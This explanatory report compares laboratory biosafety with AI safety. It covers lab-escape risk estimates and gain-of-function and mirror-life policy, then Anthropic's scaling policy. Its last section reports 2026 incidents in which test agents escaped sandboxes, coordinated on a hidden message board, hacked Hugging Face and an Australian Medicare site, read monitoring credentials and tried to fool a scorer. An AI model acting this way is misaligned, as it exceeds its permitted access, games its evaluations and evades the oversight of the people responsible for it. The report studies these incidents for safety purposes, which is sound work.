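None of the four escapes became a pandemic, so estimates of that risk have to rely on smaller accidents. The best-known estimate concerned bird flu. H5N1 influenza had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. Supporters thought such work would help them recognise dangerous mutations in nature,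 but opponents pointed out that the experiment had created a dangerous virus that might never have existed otherwise.

In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of this kind of work in three steps. They first estimated how likely a laboratory worker is to become infected. US records showed four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at BSL-3 (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year), or about 0.2% per laboratory-year.

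Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic, depending on how easily the virus spreads and how quickly health officials react. Many people with flu infect nobody, so a chain of infections can die out by luck, even if each case leads to more than one new case on average. Finally, they estimated how many people a pandemic would kill. Their range roughly matches a virus that infects a third of the about seven billion people then alive and kills between 0.1% and 60% of those it infects.

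| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Infection of a worker, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that this infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 2 million | 1.4 billion |

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the debate, quotes the result as 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The lower number looks like a mistake, since 0.01% of 2 million is 200. Few experiments could justify even 200 expected deaths a year from one laboratory.

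Fouchier started from the same data and concluded that an accident in his laboratory would cause a pandemic about once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is equivalent to one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

The main disagreement is about whether the average BSL-3 laboratory is a good guide to the risk in Fouchier's. His staff kept infected ferrets in sealed units and wore respirators. They were vaccinated against H5N1, had access to antiviral drugs, and had a plan to isolate anyone who might have been exposed. Fouchier considered his laboratory's risk far below average because of these precautions. He also fairly objected that none of the eleven American select agent infections in the data involved influenza or any other virus.

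But the absence of onward spread in those data isn't very reassuring either, since most of the infections were with bacteria that rarely pass from person to person. The bigger problem is that getting from Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures to Fouchier's takes about seven independent precautions, each cutting the risk tenfold. Real precautions are rarely that independent. A worker who is too tired to put on a respirator correctly may also fail to report a torn glove, and then nobody will start antiviral drugs or isolate the worker.

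Some accidents also bypass the precautions altogether. In early 2014, a CDC laboratory accidentally contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to a poultry laboratory, whose staff did not know what they had. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-million chance that Fouchier overlooked something like this, and that the true risk in that case is 1 in 10,000 per year. This possibility alone contributes a risk of

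1/1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

per year, which is about three times his total. Nobody understands a laboratory well enough to be that sure of a calculation, so a figure of one in 33 billion mostly shows that the calculation has left out the chance of its own error.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has weaknesses, since it rests on only four infections and a wide range for onward spread. They also used a second dataset, from one of the NIH institutes, which suggested about one infection per 100 full-time workers per year. That is roughly 70 times the crude rate per approved worker in the select agent figures, partly because the NIH rate counts only time spent in BSL-3 laboratories.

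*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a later study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of a pandemic from accidents in all such American research. That range is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would suggest for several laboratories, but much closer to their figures than to Fouchier's.

The risk also grows with the number of laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories worldwide were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would together have a 1.4% to 13% chance of causing a pandemic within ten years, even though staff at each one could reasonably consider an accident there in any given year very unlikely.

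The ethical argument does not depend on a precise estimate of the risk. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appeal to the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for medical research written after the Second World War. They argue that an experiment that puts lives at risk is justified only if its benefits outweigh the danger and researchers cannot get them more safely. This seems like the right test, so a scientist who wants to create a new pandemic virus should have to explain why studying existing strains, or harmless pieces of the virus, would not be enough.

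### American policy on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a germ new or stronger abilities. Many of these experiments are harmless, and the debate is about those that could make a germ deadlier or help it spread. In the summer of 2014, the CDC disclosed accidents with anthrax and H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. That October, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

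The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced an extra review for experiments likely to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. The review group saw only a handful of projects, partly because the agencies funding the research decided which ones to refer.

A broader policy, issued in May 2024, covered more germs and made researchers and their institutions responsible for identifying risky work. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and COGR, an association of American research universities, urged its members to start checking their current projects. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH ended support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate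 oversight, and suspended the others, according to a notice the University of Maine passed on to its researchers.

The replacement came out in July 2026, almost eleven months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that makes a germ more dangerous in any of seven ways and "could result in significant negative societal consequences." These include making it spread more easily, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct germ. Agencies can fund research that might fall under the ban only after an independent body has concluded that it does not.

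Researchers must state in writing whether their project could be dangerous, and the new body can audit up to 25% of the statements from those who answer no. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Like earlier American rules, the policy relies mostly on the government's control over federal funding. It encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, but a ban on privately funded work would need a new law.

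Under the policy, the benefits of some research, such as work towards a vaccine, should be weighed against the possible harm when deciding what is dangerous. Two reviewers could therefore agree on what an experiment would do to a virus and still disagree about whether the ban applies. The American Society for Microbiology complained that the categories are too broad and would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

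Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter rules for more than a decade, thinks the new policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. According to the same report, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If these projects are typical of what the rules catch, the rules are stopping a lot of research that has little to do with pandemics.

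Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the pause on potentially dangerous work in place until NIH has its own requirements.

### Mirror life

The 2026 policy also bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 scientists thought it would take at least another decade.

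In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence shows that they would be safe. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might not fight a mirror infection properly. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them. If the bacteria found enough food that has no left- or right-handed form, they could spread through soil and oceans, and nobody would be able to remove them.

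The scientists considered BSL-4 laboratories, as well as bacteria designed to die without a special nutrient, and concluded that neither would be safe enough because people make mistakes, bacteria evolve, and somebody could steal a sample or repeat the work elsewhere. With most germs, a laboratory can accept a small chance of escape because doctors can treat patients and an outbreak eventually ends. That reasoning doesn't apply if one escape could cause permanent damage across the planet.

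The case against mirror life is theoretical, and a mirror bacterium might starve outside the laboratory. Some scientists dispute the need for a ban now. But the benefits of a whole mirror organism are also speculative, and chemists can make individual mirror molecules for medicines without one, so society would give up little by waiting. Stopping a line of research is also much easier before laboratories, companies and careers depend on it.

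### More experiments, more accidents

The American policy bans the use of AI to design biological agents only if the work involves a foreign "entity of concern." A group of government agencies will monitor the field, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that accidents deserve more attention. Most discussion of AI and biology concerns terrorists or others who want to cause harm. GovAI expects AI to speed up biological work and help more people attempt difficult experiments.

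The number of accidents depends on how much work people do and how often it goes wrong. If AI doubled the amount of work in Canada's licensed laboratories and nothing else changed, the 71 exposure incidents of 2024 would become about 142. GovAI also worries that those doing the extra work would include hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories, which may mean no harm but have no biosafety staff.

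AI could also make each experiment safer. Robots can't be infected by pricking a finger or sniffing a culture, and software could flag expired disinfectant. In a well-run laboratory, these gains might outweigh the added risk from doing more experiments, though robots would not prevent infrastructure failures like the faulty drains at Pirbright. GovAI's argument is stronger for newcomers, who would do experiments they could not have done before.

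GovAI has four priorities. AI companies would ask for proof of biosafety training or oversight before giving anyone access to models with high-risk biological abilities. A central registry would record accidents and near misses involving AI. Insurers, investors and funders would check biosafety standards before backing a project. Automated laboratories would have their own containment standards, including conditions under which an experiment must stop until a person reviews it.

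The proposal on access could reach people whom American biosafety rules miss. A hobbyist with no government grant has no funding to lose, but may still want to use a company's model. The proposal would not work for models whose weights are public.

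## What happened when an AI company adopted levels modelled on biosafety?

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary promises about models that could cause a catastrophe. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the American biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). More dangerous models would get stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised to stop training if it could not provide them in time. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and its plan to define each future level by a list of safeguards.

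### The levels in 2023

Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. The company worried about people misusing a model, for example to make biological weapons, and about models that spread and act against their developers' wishes.

**ASL-1** was for models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. They needed no safeguards.

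**ASL-2** was for models like Claude 2, Anthropic's best at the time. These models might provide information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be of much use. Anthropic promised to limit which employees could access the weights, train its models to refuse harmful requests, and publish a description of each major model.

**ASL-3** was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Security had to be strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that stealing them would be expensive for a foreign government. The company could release a model only if world-class experts had spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get seriously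 harmful help from it and failed. After release, automated filters would screen for misuse.

**ASL-4** had no definition yet. Anthropic guessed that it would include models that had become the main source of risk in an area such as cyberattacks, or that could avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop them. Outside auditors would probably need to check the safeguards.

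Anthropic separated the risks of having a model from the risks of using it. Security had to be ready before the company trained an ASL-3 model, while the filters and expert testing were required only before anyone used it. A model's level depended on its underlying abilities, even if it normally refused to help, because a thief could remove the refusals with a little extra training.

### The tests and the promise to pause

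Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and each time their "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. The tests were meant to trigger when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

Suppose the tests trigger at 1 unit of effective compute, so that the danger starts at 6. A model tested at 0.99 units would not trigger them, and the next test would come at 3.96 units at the latest, still below 6. The scheme works only if the company knows roughly where the danger starts, and nobody had a good way to measure that.

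To test whether a model could act on its own, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. In one of them, the model had to write a program that spread to poorly protected computers on a test network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would trigger the threshold. This sounds very cautious. But a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a

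1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

chance of passing a given task, so it would still fail about a third of the time.

If a test showed that a model might be close to the next level and the security for that level was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the model was indeed that close, the pause would last until the security was in place. If it had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights and senior executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

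### How this compared with biosafety

| | American biosafety rules | Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the hazard? | CDC and NIH publish recommendations, and a committee with outside members reviews genetic modification work | Anthropic, with advice from outside experts |
| When? | Before the work starts | During and after training |
| On what evidence? | Past infections, how the germ spreads, available treatments | Tests of what the model can do |
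| Who inspects? | Government inspectors for select agents, and mostly the institution itself for other germs | An Anthropic employee who reports to the board |
| What follows a breach? | Possible loss of funding, and fines or prison under the select agent rules | An internal review and changes to the policy |

A laboratory can look up the hazards of Ebola virus before handling it, but Anthropic can test a model only after at least partly creating it. The closest biological equivalent is a gain-of-function experiment, which may create a new hazard. Reviewers have to judge such experiments in advance. Anthropic said it would forecast each model's abilities before training, but the forecasts did not commit it to any action.

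The policy also had no outside enforcement. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), and in October 2024 it admitted four instances in which it had not followed the policy exactly. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the sample tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and failed to design the tests in one area to provide the sixfold safety margin.

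Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and that seems plausible. It also deserves credit for reporting them, since outsiders might never have found out. But in three of the four cases, it responded partly by changing the rule. For instance, it extended the three-month testing interval to six months. A university that missed an NIH deadline could not extend that deadline on its own authority.

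### Planning for models that did not exist

Nobody had seen an ASL-4 model when Anthropic wrote the policy, whereas the BSL-4 list contains real viruses. The company raised this objection itself and compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it." It promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and each later level by the time it reached the one before.

Asilomar had shown that a lack of examples was not necessarily fatal. But the biologists there started with strict rules and relaxed them later, whereas Anthropic's models would stay at their current level until a test showed they were dangerous.

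In October 2024, Anthropic improved on this with version 2 of the policy, which required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the next threshold. Version 2 also clarified the term "ASL," which people had used for both models and safeguards. An ASL was now a set of safeguards, and a "capability threshold" was a level of ability that required stronger ones. This resembles the distinction between biosafety levels and risk groups. Safeguards could also vary with the use, so a model might need different ones for internal testing than for public release.

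In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. This is a good point, because a model might be excellent at biology and mediocre at AI research, and one overall rank would make little sense for it. But less than two months later, the company activated ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4. It had originally promised to define ASL-4 by that point.

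Eight days before the activation, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model, or against insiders working for a foreign government. Anthropic argued that people who wanted help with a biological weapon were more likely to trick the public version of the model than to steal its weights, and that few employees could carry out a theft.

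The comparison with biology makes this less reassuring. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at an American army laboratory, so a single insider can be enough to cause a serious breach. Theft of a model's weights may be less likely than someone tricking the model, but it is also much harder to undo.

Still, ASL-3 is the best evidence that the system worked. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons, and says that the whole standard proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

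### The 2026 rewrite

One of the three reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting the policy in February 2026 was that the test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

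Anthropic had a similar problem with AI research. Earlier that month, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace a junior researcher, but admitted that this judgment was more subjective than it would like.

Another reason was politics. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the US government was more interested in economic growth and competition. Finally, Anthropic did not think it could meet the highest security standards alone. The research organisation RAND grades security from SL1 to SL5 by the attackers it can stop, and describes SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable governments, as "currently not possible."

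Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The latest version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026.

| What models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
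| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend the ASL-3 safeguards to more uses and advise governments | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security close to SL4 |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour and on how the company monitors them | A strong argument that models will not do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
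| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Record and analyse all critical development work, and research better security | A strong argument that covers hostile governments, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for its existing safeguards, but Appendix B says a fixed list of safeguards for future models would be "overly rigid." Anthropic thinks developers should instead choose their own safeguards and argue that their systems are safe. This is similar to the WHO's decision to replace fixed laboratory levels with risk assessment, and it has the same weakness, because someone has to judge whether the argument is sound. Anthropic thinks an outside body should do this for the whole industry, but no such body has the power to do it.

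The company also raised its threshold for a catastrophe from thousands of deaths to threats to human existence or the stability of the world.

### Risk Reports and delays

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the benefits worth the risk. The reports also cover models that only employees use, if those pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Such models can do damage inside the company before the public sees them. The chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy approve each report. If they justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group that helps choose the board, must also agree.

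At least 200 employees see the full version. An outside reviewer must see it too if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information.

The remaining part of the promise to pause is in Appendix A. Anthropic will delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon build one has good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

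In the third and most likely situation, several companies are close together, and at least one of them either has weak safeguards or won't reveal enough for anyone to judge them. Anthropic hasn't promised to delay in that case, although it says it would strongly consider it.

### A threshold that Anthropic reached

The threshold for automated research has already tested the new policy. A company reaches it if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly a major reason why progress has doubled and seems likely to accelerate further. Suppose computing power and better methods normally make models nine times "larger" each year in effective terms. At double speed, they would make two years of progress in one, which means

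9 × 9 = 81

times larger.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the full version and other private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

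On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Acting on a forecast is sensible, because evidence of faster research appears only after the research is done. The company had also admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards.

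But the consequences were much weaker than they would have been in 2023, when crossing a threshold without the right security meant a pause in training. In November 2026, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications." Outsiders also cannot check the forecast, because the company has not said which future models it means or how much it expects them to speed up its research.

### Would a pause by one company help?

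Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that the total risk depends on every developer. If it stopped for a year because its safeguards were not ready, while a less careful competitor continued, the world would still get the dangerous model, from a company with worse safeguards. Anthropic would also lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models.

This is a serious argument, but every company can use it. If they all do, none slows down, even if all would prefer a slower race. It also assumes that a pause would not change what anyone else does. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, points out that a pause would be a credible sign that the company takes the danger seriously and might prompt others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model would attract less attention.

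Anthropic had rejected a related argument in 2023, when it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. But the original promise allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to disaster. In version 2, Anthropic widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

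Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would really pause. They disliked the rewritten policy at first but came to see it as more honest. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have been extremely expensive, so the company had a reason not to admit it. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. They still worry, mainly that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work.

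In one example of this grading, Anthropic aimed to build an internal system at least as good at getting past its biological and chemical weapons filters as everyone in its public reward programme combined. The company declared success in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The result may well be genuine, but Anthropic set the goal, built the system and decided that it had passed.

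Other critics are much harsher. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible.

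The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges." According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers' main example is the abandoned promise to pause. "Weakened" is fair, but "quietly" is less so, since Anthropic explained the change in a public post. "Quietly" better describes the November threshold announcement.

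Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute and signed the statement, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI immediately and to campaign for laws that make its competitors stop too (Future of Life Institute, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for limits on how fast AI can improve itself and for outside evaluators inside AI companies. But he considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The main dispute is therefore about what Anthropic should do before such a law exists.

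Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, alongside Amodei's essay, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone. The pause is evidence against that view and shows that a company can act cautiously without having promised to. However, pausing releases does not by itself stop Anthropic from training new models or using them for its own research, which is where the risk from automated research would arise.

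### Was biosafety to blame?

By comparison, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies do not use biosafety levels. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the April 2025 version, it tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement separately. A model with "High" ability in any of these needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. But OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change publicly and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

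Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets "critical capability levels" for each dangerous ability and recommends a security level for each. In February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, the company already described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one developer adopted them.

All three companies made some of their safeguards depend on their competitors, though only Anthropic had borrowed from biosafety. Competition therefore explains why Anthropic dropped the pause better than the biosafety analogy does. Even with a perfect list of dangerous models, Anthropic would still have had to choose between stopping and keeping up.

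The biosafety model is partly why the attempt to define future levels failed. A single scale of levels suits germs better than AI models, which have many separate abilities, and it is hard to list safeguards for a hazard that nobody has seen. Anthropic was right to separate abilities from safeguards and to drop its promise to define each new level in advance.

The ambiguous tests are a harder case. Biologists also disagree about new organisms, but a researcher who wants to work with one cannot always settle the question alone. When Anthropic was unsure whether ASL-3 was needed, it chose caution, and the cost was manageable. Safeguards at the higher levels were much more expensive, and Anthropic kept the decision about those levels for itself.

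## Can AI systems be contained during development?

In 2026, AI developers repeatedly failed to contain models that they were still training or testing. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of several outside organisations, including an Australian government agency. In most cases neither the developer nor the victim noticed for weeks or months.

### What containment means for AI

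A developer can limit what a model can reach during testing, usually by running it in a sandbox without internet access. The developer can also limit who uses the model and protect the weights from theft.

One of these limits can fail while the others hold. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company tightly restricted access to it. Unauthorised users reportedly reached it the same day through an outside vendor, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. Anthropic can close a misused account, but it can't cut off a thief who has the weights, because the thief would be running a separate copy.

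Theft of weights is also hard to notice, because the thief takes a copy and the owner still has the original. The copy works exactly as well. A stolen virus can multiply too, but keeping it alive takes laboratory skills, whereas running a stolen model takes only enough computers.

The idea of an isolated AI facility is older than today's models. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed confining an advanced AI to a sealed system and restricting how it could communicate with people. In 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth suggested in the *Financial Times* that anyone trying to build superhuman AI should have to work in a single, highly secure facility with no internet connection. Like a BSL-4 laboratory, the facility would concentrate the most dangerous work in one place and check whatever left. The leading companies did not build such a facility. OpenAI's test agents ran on shared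 cloud computers, and many needed to download software to do their tasks.

### Warning signs

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into other organisations' systems during a hacking test, the earliest known break-in of that year. Anthropic did not find out until August. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the company reported in April that Mythos Preview had escaped from a sandbox in an earlier internal test, after researchers told it to try, and that the model then published details of what it had done. So by spring, developers had good reason to think that a sandbox might not contain a model.

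The trouble at OpenAI began when agents had tasks they could not complete. On May 8, an agent in training needed files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to get online anyway and failed. On May 12, another agent left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the note and added their own, so agents that should have been working separately could now exchange messages. By May 26, some of them had reached the internet.

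Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as forbidden internet access. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to agents using the board during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the server. Security staff took it offline, found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, the leaders responsible for the response still did not understand that the agents had been working together.

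### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents had a new message board by July 8 and internet access soon after. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of software.

Hugging Face discovered the attack without OpenAI's help and disclosed it on July 16. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

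Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to agents breaking into its own research network. The agents had read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On July 20, OpenAI connected this activity to the attack on Hugging Face and told the company. OpenAI made this public the next day, about eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board.

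OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating in similar ways.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of meeting on the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but their written reasoning assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

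### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) made them public on July 30.

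These models reached real systems without having to escape. Anthropic and an outside testing company had misunderstood each other, so the test environment was online even though the models' instructions said it was not. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

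The three incidents involved six test runs, or

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.00004

which is about one run in 23,500. A laboratory that did ten experiments every working day would take about nine years to do that many. An AI company can do them in months, so it needs a much lower failure rate per test to have equally few accidents. The rate is only a rough guide, because one set-up error affected many runs at once.

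In a separate case, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose researchers had deliberately given it internet access. The institute found no sandbox escape and no real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Meta has also admitted that its models hacked real systems during testing.

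### The breach in Australia

On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The agent read internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI and the Australian government found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

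This agent broke in while doing an ordinary research task. The other break-ins happened during hacking tests, so the instruction to attack something might explain them.

OpenAI found the breach during a review of past training and tests, and had a written record of it by August 12. It did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed an address for tips from the public. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows from documents tabled in parliament that the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. OpenAI's delay was much longer, but the government's delay suggests that it too had no quick way to handle such a report.

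Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 23 and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*. OpenAI apologised on September 29. It said it had wanted to investigate first and give a full account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. Agents had also breached a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department. On October 6 the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

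| | Hugging Face | Medicare website | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | July 11 | June 19 | From April |
| Did the victim notice first? | Yes | No | No, for the two that Anthropic could reach |
| Developer found out | July 20 | By August 12 | July 24 |
| Developer told the victim | July 20 | September 10 | July 27 |
| Delay from break-in to notice | 9 days | 83 days | At least 88 days for the earliest |

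### How these compare with laboratory escapes

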